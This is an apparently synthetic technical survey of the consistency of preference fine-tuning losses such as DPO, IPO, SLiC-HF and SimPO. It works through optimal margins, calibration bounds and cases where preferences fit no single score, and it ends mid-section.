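# Consistency and failure modes of ranking losses used for preference fine-tuning

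## Which losses are used for preference fine-tuning, and what does consistency mean?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training, after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. Developers adjust the model using judgments that one response to a prompt is better than another, which are often easier to collect than expert answers. For each comparison, the loss is a number that measures how badly the model ranks the two responses. An optimizer changes the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

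Developers want a model that ranks few pairs wrongly, but the number of wrongly ranked pairs changes in jumps and gives an optimizer no useful gradient. They therefore minimize a loss that is a smoother function of the model's scores. A model can do fairly well on this loss and still rank many pairs wrongly. Consistency rules this out in the limit, though its exact meaning depends on what the scores are and which models the optimizer can choose from.

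### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Each example in a preference data set consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The responses may come from any source. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by several other models. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) sampled five responses per prompt from the model to be trained, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the best and the worst as a pair. These data are close to on-policy, which means that the model being trained wrote the responses.

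Judges disagree, so each comparison has a preference probability η(x, y, y′), the chance that a judge prefers y to y′ as a response to x. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an average over people, so if four judges in five would pick y, η is 0.8. This number is rarely available in training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the vast majority of data sets at the time either had a single rater per pair or gave only the aggregated verdict.

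Most methods add an assumption about η. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score r(x, y) and makes the preference probability depend on the difference between two scores:

η(x, y, y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of one gives about 0.73, and a lead of two about 0.88. The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to whole rankings. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. The derivation of DPO relies on this invariance.

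### From a reward model to a direct loss

The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that outputs one number per response, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). This is the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley-Terry model. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The second stage takes a lot of memory and computation. Zhao and colleagues point to the extra networks, which can be as large as the language model and are normally kept in memory with it, and to generating text inside the training loop.

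*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one loss on the language model itself can replace both stages. DPO follows from the RLHF objective in four steps.

The starting point is what the second stage of RLHF tries to achieve. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model under training gives to response y, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which fine-tuning starts. For each prompt the objective is to maximize

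E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses written by π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses, and it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The constant β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the model could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

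The second step solves this problem exactly. The best model is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the short proof. Rearranging the terms shows that the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the unique maximum. The formula is hard to use directly, because estimating Z(x) means summing over an enormous space of texts.

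In the third step, taking logarithms turns the formula around and expresses the reward through the model that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The fourth step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and the term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. With the model under training in place of π_r, the maximum-likelihood loss for one pair becomes

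−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ).

This is the DPO loss. The quantity β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) replaces the reward model's output, and researchers call it the implicit reward. It is zero for every response when training begins, because the two models are then identical, so each pair starts with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. Each pair's gradient has a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the preferred response's implicit reward rises relative to the other's. According to Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

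They also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is, up to a constant for each prompt, the implicit reward of some probability distribution over responses, so the change of variables loses no generality. But a network of fixed size cannot represent every such distribution. The equivalence with RLHF also concerns the exact optimum. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, caution that arguments of this kind rely heavily on global minimization, and they construct a small example in which gradient descent on the penalty implied by the offline loss need not reduce the model's KL divergence from the reference.

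### Four losses and their margins

The fourth step depends very little on the logistic function. Tang and colleagues observe that learning a reward from pairs is a binary classification problem, and that any reasonable classification loss becomes a preference loss when the log ratios replace the rewards. A loss can then be described by the score that the model gives to a response and the function applied to the margin m, which is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one.

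| Method | Score of a response y | Loss for a pair with margin m | Where the pairwise loss is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) | log(1 + exp(−m)) | nowhere finite; it falls as long as m grows |
| IPO | log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) | (m − 1/(2β))² | at m = 1/(2β) |
| SLiC-HF | log π(y) | max(0, γ − m), plus a cross-entropy term | at any m of γ or more |
| SimPO | β · log π(y) / (length of y) | log(1 + exp(γ − m)) | nowhere finite; it falls as long as m grows |

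Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) so that the penalty for leaving the reference model would remain effective even when every judge agrees. In that case, the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas IPO's squared loss is lowest at a specific margin and rises beyond it. Papers define β differently, so its values cannot be compared directly. Tang and colleagues write the IPO loss with its minimum at 1/β, which makes their β twice the one in the table.

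SLiC-HF, short for Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback, applies the hinge loss used in support vector machines. The loss is zero once the margin reaches a target γ, which Zhao and colleagues write as δ and set to 1 in their experiments. The formula has no reference model, which saves the memory that a second copy of the weights would need. Instead, a separate term, −λ log π of some good target text, keeps the model near its starting point. In their comparison, Tang and colleagues use "SLiC" for a different loss, a hinge loss on the log ratios without the extra term.

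SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) also drops the reference model, and scores a response by its average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Meng and colleagues chose the average because it is roughly the quantity that guides generation, and because a sum, which falls with every additional token, penalizes long responses. Their target margin γ shifts the logistic curve, so a correctly ordered pair still has a substantial loss if the preferred response leads by less than γ. They got good results with γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and β between 2 and 2.5.

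Different losses can give quite different training signals for the same model and the same pair, as an invented example shows. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and a log probability of −120 under the trained model, up from −130 under the reference model. The rejected response has 40 tokens and a log probability of −60, down from −55. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 1.0 and −0.5, so DPO has a margin of 1.5 and a small loss of 0.20. IPO has a margin of 15 against a target of 5, so training would shrink the margin. SLiC-HF has a margin of −60, which counts as a serious misranking. SimPO compares average log probabilities of −1.2 and −1.5 per token, which ranks the pair correctly, but with β = 2 its margin is 0.6, below a γ of 1.

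### Surrogate loss, risk and consistency

All these functions stand in for the 0-1 ranking loss, which equals 1 when the order of the model's scores disagrees with the judge's label and 0 when it agrees. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) write it for language models with a label w that is +1 if the judge prefers y and −1 otherwise. The loss is 1 whenever w differs from the sign of the score difference. They treat equal scores as a preference for y, while others give ties half credit. A surrogate loss replaces this step function with a function Φ of the label times the score difference, such as the logistic curve.

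A model's risk is its average loss over the whole population of prompts, pairs and judges, not just the training set. The 0-1 risk often cannot be zero. For example, on a pair with η = 0.8, even the best possible ranking disagrees with one judge in five. It is therefore more useful to measure excess risk, which is the risk minus the lowest risk that any scoring function could achieve. This definition applies to both the 0-1 loss and the surrogate. A surrogate is consistent if driving its excess risk to zero always drives the excess 0-1 risk to zero. A calibration inequality bounds the excess 0-1 risk in terms of the excess surrogate risk.

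The definition becomes concrete with a single pair. Let η = 0.8 and let d be the score of y minus the score of y′. The 0-1 risk is 0.2 if d is positive and 0.8 if d is negative. The logistic risk is

0.8 · log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + 0.2 · log(1 + eᵈ),

and its minimum, about 0.50, lies at d = log 4, or roughly 1.39, which is exactly the difference that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to a probability of 0.8. At d = 0 the risk is 0.69, and for negative d it is higher still. So once the excess logistic risk is below 0.19, the order must be right. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, made this the general test for classification losses: for every η other than one half, forcing the score to have the wrong sign must strictly raise the lowest attainable surrogate risk.

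The same pair also shows that consistency guarantees little away from the minimum, where one model can have a lower surrogate loss than another but rank worse. A model with d = 5 ranks the pair correctly but is far too confident, and its logistic risk is about 1.01. A model with d = −0.1 ranks the pair wrongly but has a risk of 0.72.

Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a classifier: a finite sample, a limited set of functions to choose from, and the use of a surrogate loss. Classical consistency isolates the effect of the surrogate by assuming averages over the full population and a free choice among all measurable functions. Neither assumption holds for a fine-tuned language model. Mohri and Zhong therefore use H-consistency, which requires the same kind of guarantee relative to a restricted set H of models, such as neural networks with a particular architecture.

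### Implicit rewards, raw probabilities and written responses

"Ranking error" has no meaning until someone says which score does the ranking. For DPO the score is the implicit reward, and a theorem about its loss is a theorem about the order of implicit rewards. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call the corresponding measure contextual preference accuracy. In terms of the model's behaviour, DPO ranks a pair correctly when

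π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) > π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x),

that is, when training has moved the odds between the two responses in favour of the preferred one.

Likelihood ranking accuracy measures the order of raw probabilities. It is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Chen and colleagues regard it as the more practical of the two measures, because users receive samples from π, not from a ratio. In the invented pair above, DPO's implicit rewards are in the right order, yet the rejected response remains e⁶⁰ times as probable as the preferred one. The raw order can also be right while the implicit rewards are in the wrong order. This happens if the log probability of the preferred response goes from −50 under the reference model to −52 after training, and that of the rejected response goes from −60 to −58.

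Most people who fine-tune a model care about the quality of what it writes, which neither kind of ranking accuracy measures. The usual measure is a win rate, which is how often human or machine judges prefer the model's answers to fresh prompts over a baseline's. Both kinds of ranking accuracy concern a fixed pair of texts, which may have come from other models and which the trained model might almost never produce. Even if the model orders the two perfectly, the probability of both can fall, and the lost probability then goes to responses that no judge has compared. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) describes this fall, called likelihood displacement, as a known empirical pitfall of DPO. A model may also write well while ranking the pairs in some data set poorly.

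A guarantee for one of these targets is therefore not a guarantee for the others, and the choice of loss partly determines which target a theorem can address. Results for DPO and IPO concern probability relative to the reference model, whereas the hinge term of SLiC-HF acts on raw log probabilities. SimPO's per-token average is harder to classify. Meng and colleagues present it as the score closest to generation, but Chen and colleagues doubt that ranking responses by length-normalized likelihood means much in practice, since it is unclear how to sample from such likelihoods.

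## When does a pairwise loss recover which of two responses is preferred?

The easiest case for any loss is unlimited data and a model that can assign a number d to each pair of responses (y, y′) directly, without computing it from scores of the individual responses. A positive d predicts that judges prefer y to y′, and a negative d predicts the opposite. Since each pair's d can be set independently, an optimizer can minimize the loss on each pair separately. If a loss gives the wrong order in this case, more data or a larger network will not help.

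Let Φ be the loss as a function of the margin. A share η of the judgments on a pair favours y and contributes Φ(d). The other judgments favour y′, which reverses the margin, so they contribute Φ(−d). The expected loss is

C(d) = η · Φ(d) + (1 − η) · Φ(−d).

The loss recovers the order if C is lowest at a positive d whenever η is above one half, and at a negative d whenever η is below one half. The two cases are symmetric, so we only need to consider η above one half.

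### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if a score with the wrong sign always has a higher expected loss than the best possible score. They proved that a convex Φ has this property exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there.

The slope of C at zero is (2η − 1) · Φ′(0), which is negative when η is above one half and Φ′(0) is below zero. C therefore decreases as d rises from zero. Because C is convex, it is also higher at every negative d than at zero. A tie or a wrong order therefore has a higher expected loss than some small positive d. If Φ′(0) were zero or positive, C would not decrease to the right of zero, so no positive d would have a lower expected loss than a tie.

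Differentiability matters because a kink at zero can keep the minimum there. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals exp(−2m) for margins m up to zero and exp(−m) above. This loss is convex and always decreasing, yet on a pair with η = 0.6 the slope of C is −0.8 just left of zero and +0.2 just right of it, so the best d is zero. The same happens for every η from one third to two thirds. A hinge loss with no target margin, max(0, −m), is worse because a tie is optimal for every η. If the margin consists of log ratios to the reference model, it is zero when training starts from that model, so training could make no progress. A positive target margin γ removes the problem by moving the kink away from zero.

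The commonly used losses all meet the condition. Their slope at zero is −0.5 for the logistic loss, −2c for a squared loss with target c, −1 for a hinge loss with any positive γ, and about −0.73 for SimPO's shifted logistic loss with γ = 1. Tang and colleagues require the same of every loss in their family.

Convexity makes the condition easy to check, but a loss can recover the order without being convex. Bartlett and colleagues also treat the loss 1 − tanh(m), which levels off at both ends. Its expected value on a pair is 1 − (2η − 1) · tanh(d), so if η is above one half, the expected loss keeps falling as d grows. Training would get the order right and then push d towards infinity, even if the judges were split 51 to 49.

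### Order and strength of preference

The position of the minimum depends on the loss, and a little calculus gives it for each of the main types.

For the logistic loss, setting the slope of C to zero gives η · (1 − σ(d)) = (1 − η) · σ(d), so σ(d) = η. The best d is therefore log(η / (1 − η)), the log-odds of the preference.

For the squared loss with target c, C is η(d − c)² + (1 − η)(d + c)², which is smallest at d = (2η − 1)c. IPO sets c = 1/(2β).

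With the hinge loss, C has its minimum at a corner instead of a smooth point. Between −γ and γ, C equals γ − (2η − 1)d, which falls linearly as d increases when η is above one half. Beyond γ, the judgments in favour of y add nothing to C, while the loss from the opposing judgments keeps rising. The best d is therefore γ when η is above one half and −γ when η is below one half.

| Loss | Best d | η = 0.6 | η = 0.9 |
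|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(η / (1 − η)) | 0.405 | 2.197 |
| Squared, c = 1 (IPO) | (2η − 1)c | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hinge, γ = 1 (SLiC-HF) | γ or −γ | 1 | 1 |
| Shifted logistic, γ = 1 (SimPO) | log of the root of a quadratic | 0.73 | 3.10 |

Every entry has the right sign. We can also recover η from d, as σ(d) for the logistic loss and (1 + d/c)/2 for the squared loss. The shifted logistic loss allows this too, although its margins are larger than the log-odds. The hinge loss does not let us recover η, because it gives the same margin to a pair that splits judges 51 to 49 and a pair that splits them 99 to 1.

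Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write DPO's optimal odds between the two responses as the reference model's odds multiplied by (η / (1 − η))^(1/β). With β = 0.1, a 60:40 preference multiplies the odds by about 58, and a 90:10 preference by about 3.5 billion. IPO at the same nominal β multiplies them by 2.7 and 55. A hinge loss in the form *Cal-DPO* (2024) uses, max(0, 1 − βh), where h is the difference of log ratios, multiplies them by about 22,000 in both cases. These results are consistent with Tang and colleagues' warning that losses which agree on the sign can differ drastically in their predictions. Tuning β for each method brings the multipliers closer together, but at any given β the hinge optimum is the same for a weak preference as for a strong one.

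Even the logistic loss recovers only η, which describes how the judges behave. Reading d as a difference in quality also requires knowing how judges turn quality into choices. For preference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.999, the differences in quality are in the ratio 1 to 17 if the judges' noise is logistic, but 1 to 12 if it is normal. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) treats the curve relating quality differences to preference probabilities as unknown. One method in the paper fits the model and the best-fitting increasing curve together, and Kallus proves that it converges to the policy with the highest average reward for a fixed divergence from the reference model. The proof still assumes that a single reward underlies the preferences and that the model class contains the optimal policy.

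### From excess loss to ranking error

Consistency describes a limit, and, as Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) point out in *Beyond Surrogates*, it does not tell how fast ranking improves on the way there. For DPO, Wills and colleagues give both the limit and a rate. Their contextual preference accuracy is the probability that the sign of d agrees with a judge's choice, with half credit for ties. They prove that every minimizer of the logistic risk maximizes this accuracy. They also prove that, for any model,

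(best accuracy) − (accuracy of the model) ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk).

They present both results as standard consequences of logistic loss theory and say that only the application to DPO and its interpretation are new.

The proof of the inequality starts with a single pair. Let q = σ(d) be the model's predicted probability. If the model orders the pair wrongly, q and η lie on opposite sides of one half, and the loss in accuracy is at most 2|η − q|. The excess logistic risk on the pair equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between Bernoulli distributions with probabilities η and q. Pinsker's inequality bounds |η − q| by the square root of half this divergence. Combining the two bounds gives the inequality for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it because the square root is concave.

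The inequality allows an excess error of √0.04 = 0.2 when the excess risk is 0.02, even though 0.02 is small compared with DPO's starting loss of 0.69. If the best possible ranking agreed with 80 per cent of judgments, the model might agree with only 60 per cent. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.02 requires an excess risk of at most 0.0002.

An ordinary data set can come very close to the bound. If every pair splits the judges 60 to 40 and the model narrowly reverses the majority preference on each one, its accuracy is 0.4 instead of 0.6, but its excess risk is only 0.0201. When preferences are clearer, the same excess risk allows a much smaller loss of accuracy. Reversing a 90:10 pair adds at least 0.368 to the risk on that pair, so if all pairs are of this kind, an average excess risk of 0.02 allows the model to reverse only about 5 per cent of them, which lowers accuracy by 0.04.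 Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this improvement for data in which η is rarely close to one half.

Their results also show an advantage of ignoring strength, as the hinge loss does. With γ = 1, its excess ranking error is at most its excess loss. For the squared loss with c = 1, the bound is the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 allows an excess ranking error of 0.14. The losses have different scales, so these figures alone do not establish which is better, but near the optimum a linear bound is much tighter than a square root. This does not mean that the hinge loss ranks better in practice, since one loss may be harder to bring close to its minimum than another.

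This accuracy is computed from implicit rewards, not raw probabilities, so every pair is tied at the start of DPO and the accuracy is exactly 0.5, whatever the quality of the reference model. The less preferred response can remain more probable even when the accuracy is perfect. For example, if the reference model makes that response 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one, it is still about 17 times as probable at the DPO optimum for a 60:40 preference with β = 0.1.

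The guarantee is also weak if no network in the chosen class comes near the lowest possible risk. Mohri and Zhong use H-consistency for this case.

### Losses that reward honest probabilities

The theory of proper losses explains why some losses recover how strongly a response is preferred as well as which one is preferred. Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster announces q. A loss is proper if q = p minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other q does. Log loss, which is the negative log of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, and squared error are both strictly proper.

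A preference loss can become such a forecasting loss when a link function turns the margin into a probability. DPO combines the log loss with the logistic link. IPO's squared loss is the squared forecasting error with q = (1 + d/c)/2, up to a constant factor. No link can turn the hinge loss into such a forecasting loss, because the optimal margin is the same for every η above one half.

Again, the loss need not be convex. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(m))², as a candidate that no preference method had yet used. It is not convex because it levels off for very negative margins. But it is the squared forecasting error under the logistic link, and its expected value on a pair is lowest at the same log-odds as DPO's.

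Kim and colleagues use a related idea to construct a family of losses that includes DPO. They fit the model's ratio exp(−m), where m is the DPO margin, to (1 − η)/η, the odds against the preferred response. They measure the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a strictly convex function and its tangent line. Each choice of convex function gives a different loss that needs only the usual preference pairs. They prove that, given enough model capacity, every loss in the family has the same optimal policy as DPO.

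Another member of the family is exp(−m) − m. Its expected slope on a pair is also zero when the margin equals the log-odds, but its gradient weights are larger. At a margin of 3 the weight is 0.05 for DPO and 1.05 for this loss, so training keeps increasing the margin on pairs that the model already ranks well. At a margin of −3 the weights are 0.95 and 21. In the reported experiments, members of the family improved on DPO in both win rate and diversity of responses, and the best one brought an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a length-controlled win rate of 55.9 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. These losses share the same optimum, so consistency cannot explain the differences, which must come from limited data, limited capacity or the path of optimization.

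Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further in *DPO Unchained* and argue that designers need neither convexity nor the Bradley-Terry model. Their choice model lets judges decline to choose and covers SimPO's target margin. Under this model, with γ = 1 and equal scores, each response has a 27 per cent chance of winning, and there is a 46 per cent chance that the judge chooses neither. Their main theorem is that any loss that strictly decreases with the margin fits some strictly proper loss, whatever the choice model.

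The theorem guarantees less about ranking than it appears to. A proper loss for a yes-or-no event has two halves, one for each outcome, and the theorem matches the training loss to only one of them. Pairwise training uses the same function for both orders of a pair. This makes no difference for a symmetric loss such as DPO's, but in general it does. For example, the kinked exponential loss of Bartlett and colleagues is strictly decreasing, so the theorem covers it, but its optimum gives two responses the same score even when one is preferred 60% of the time.

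The theorem also does not cover IPO, whose loss rises again when the margin goes beyond its target. Zhou and colleagues warn that such losses can cause problems in optimization. This concern is separate from consistency, because the best margin, (2η − 1)c, never lies beyond the target. Their experiment, which they call a toy, is largely inconclusive. Three versions of a new loss won 44.6, 54.5 and 53.0 per cent of comparisons against the exponential loss.

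### From free numbers to scores

*Cal-DPO* says a potential advantage of SLiC and IPO is that they do not require Bradley-Terry preferences. The logistic loss does not require them either if d can be chosen freely for each pair, because its optimum is then the log-odds of η, however η arose. The assumption matters once each d has to be the difference between two scores, as it does in all these methods.

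The margins that minimize a loss on each pair separately may not be achievable with a single set of scores. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds, and judges prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.6 each. They then prefer A to C with probability 0.692. The best margins under the logistic loss are 0.405, 0.405 and 0.811, which add up, apart from rounding, so a single set of scores can produce all three. The best margins under the squared loss are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.385, which nearly add up. Under the hinge loss they are 1, 1 and 1, which no scores can produce. Tang and colleagues therefore only conjecture that some results for predictions chosen separately for each pair carry over to scores, for instance when the Bradley-Terry assumption roughly holds. When that assumption fails, even the log-odds need not add up, and Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch with a quantity called triangle-curl.

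## What is recovered when no single score fits the preferences?

When every margin is a difference between two scores, the margins around any three responses A, B and C to the same prompt must satisfy

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Judges are under no such constraint. Suppose they prefer A to B with probability 0.55, A to C with probability 0.55, and B to C with probability 0.95. There is nothing irrational about this, and the order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. But the log-odds are 0.20, 0.20 and 2.94, and going round the triangle gives 0.20 + 2.94 − 0.20 = 2.94 instead of zero. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences under the logistic link.

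### Triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl of the triangle. The triangle-curl of a set of preferences is the squared curl averaged over prompts and triples of independently drawn responses. It is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

They use it to bound how well DPO can do. The expected logistic loss on a pair has a second derivative of at most 1/4, so missing the true log-odds by t costs at most t²/8. The scores that come closest to the log-odds in mean square give each response its average log-odds against a random alternative. The squared error that remains is one third of the triangle-curl. For a class of models S, the lowest achievable excess risk is therefore at most

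(1/8) · (approximation error of S) + (1/24) · (triangle-curl),

where the approximation error is the mean squared gap between the score differences that S can produce and those of the ideal scores. A larger network can make the first term as small as we like, but the second term depends only on the judges.

Wills and colleagues add a lower bound to show that the second term is a real obstacle. If all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess risk is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. The two bounds can be far apart. In the example above, with the three responses equally likely to be drawn, the triangle-curl is 1.93. The upper bound is 0.080 and the lower bound is about 0.0008, while the best possible scores have an excess risk of 0.047.

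A fit can have positive excess risk and still get the order right. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and A to C with probability 0.6 each, the curl is 0.41, but the best logistic fit predicts 0.57, 0.57 and 0.63, which are all above one half, as they should be. A loss can also get the order wrong when the curl is almost zero.

### When the preferences fit but the loss does not

Under Bradley-Terry, the margins that minimize the squared loss on each pair separately do not quite add up, whereas those for the logistic loss do. The mismatch grows as preferences become clearer. For three responses with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a target margin of 1, the best squared-loss margins are 0.462 for each adjacent pair and 0.762 for the outer pair, but the two adjacent margins sum to 0.924. If all pairs are equally common, minimizing the squared loss over all three gives margins of 0.408, 0.408 and 0.816.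 These margins preserve the order of the responses, but the probabilities computed from them are slightly wrong.

When some pairs are compared much more often than others, minimizing the squared loss can even rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose four responses W, X, Y and Z have Bradley-Terry scores of 0.1, −2.9, −1.4 and 0, and nearly all comparisons are of W with X, X with Y, and Y with Z. The true differences along this chain are 3, −1.5 and −1.4, which add up to a lead of 0.1 for W over Z. The squared loss compresses large differences more than small ones, so the fitted differences are about 0.905, −0.635 and −0.604. These add up to −0.33, which ranks Z above W.

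Each of these losses is safe for the preference model it matches, so the logistic loss is not better in general. The squared loss matches a model in which η rises linearly with the score difference. If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the squared-loss margins are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the first two sum exactly to the third, but the log-odds do not add up this way.

The hinge loss can fail even with equal comparison counts. Suppose judges prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.51, 2 to 3 with probability 0.70, and 1 to 3 with probability 0.71. These preferences are very nearly Bradley-Terry, since the log-odds of the first two add up to 0.887 and those of the third are 0.895. With a target margin of 1, we can compare two sets of scores:

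| Scores of 1, 2, 3 | Loss on 1 and 2 | Loss on 2 and 3 | Loss on 1 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 2.45 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 2.18 |

The hinge loss has a unique optimum, at which responses 1 and 2 have the same score. Raising the score of response 1 by a small amount t reduces the loss on the pair of 1 and 2 by 0.02t, but it pushes the margin between 1 and 3 past the target, which adds 0.29t. Lowering the score of response 2 by t instead adds 0.40t on the pair of 2 and 3. More data will not break the tie, even though the hinge loss passes the test for a single pair.

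Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, found this gap between single pairs and whole sets in an older problem, ranking positive items above negative ones. AUC is the chance that a random positive item outranks a random negative one. Each item has its own probability of being positive. If one item in a pair is positive and the other negative, the probability that a particular one is the positive item is a logistic function of the difference in their log-odds, so the Bradley-Terry model holds automatically. Gao and Zhou proved that calibration is necessary for consistency but not sufficient. Their counterexample for the hinge loss also has three items, two of which end up tied.

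Gao and Zhou also show that a loss is consistent if it is convex, differentiable everywhere and never increasing, with a negative slope at zero. Under these conditions, a minimizer must score the better of two items higher, because otherwise the slope of the total loss could not be zero in both scores. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses qualify, as does SimPO's shifted logistic loss. IPO's squared loss does not, because it rises beyond its target. The ordinary hinge loss fails only because of the kink at its target margin, and Gao and Zhou show that rounding off the kink slightly restores consistency. They also show that the hinge loss is consistent when labels contain no noise, which for preference data would mean unanimous judges.

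### When the preferences do not fit

When Bradley-Terry fails, the scores learned with the logistic loss depend heavily on how often each pair appears in the data, which they would not if Bradley-Terry held and the model could express the right scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that logistic training minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often the data compare them, so the learned scores are a compromise that favours the common pairs.

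Preference data fit the Bradley–Terry model if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other. The matching score is then log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)), where p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. A dataset can be built this way deliberately, for instance by taking every preferred response from a "good" generator and every rejected response from a "bad" one. The score then measures how much more likely the first generator is to write a response than the second, so a good fit is not evidence that the score measures quality.

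When all pairs are equally common, the compromise has a simple description. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the slope in each score is zero, which means that

average over opponents of σ(s_i − s_j) = average over opponents of η(i, j).

The left side is the predicted average win probability of response i, which is larger for responses with higher scores. The scores therefore rank the responses by their actual average win probabilities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* and point out that this is the ranking given by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average performance against all the others. The squared loss gives the same order because its best score for a response is proportional to the response's average win probability minus one half.

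We can now work out the opening example:

| Pair | Judges' preference | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| B over C | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The average win probabilities are 0.55 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.25 for C. Both losses therefore put B first, although most judges prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. (A hinge loss with target margin 1 ties A and B.) More data or capacity does not change this. Ranking accuracy falls only modestly, since the order B, A, C matches 65 per cent of judgments and the order A, B, C matches 68.3 per cent.

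The ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data and how often each pair is compared. Without C, A would come first. A also comes first, under both the logistic and the squared loss, if A and B are compared more than four times as often as each of the other pairs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists sensitivity to clones among Borda's known weaknesses, meaning that adding options similar to existing ones can change the winner. In preference data, the options are whatever responses the developer happened to sample, so near-copies of a weak response can affect how two good ones are ranked.

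Whether B is the wrong answer depends on the aim. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option head to head. But B is more likely than A to beat an alternative picked at random, and its advantage over C is large. The case for choosing the Condorcet winner seems stronger in an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, even though a majority ranks blue first.

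A fitted reward can fail to recover the majority order even when an available reward could express it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen with rewards that are linear in a response's features, even with equal comparison counts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the paper's counterexample as one in which a linear reward could have expressed the majority order. In that example, the fitted reward also ranks one response above another even though every voter prefers the second.

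### How bad can a convex loss be?

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, study a more general problem, in which each example is a query with a set of results and weighted preferences among them. The aim is to find the order with the smallest total weight of violated preferences. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so a convex loss that could be minimized efficiently and always led to the best order would imply P = NP.

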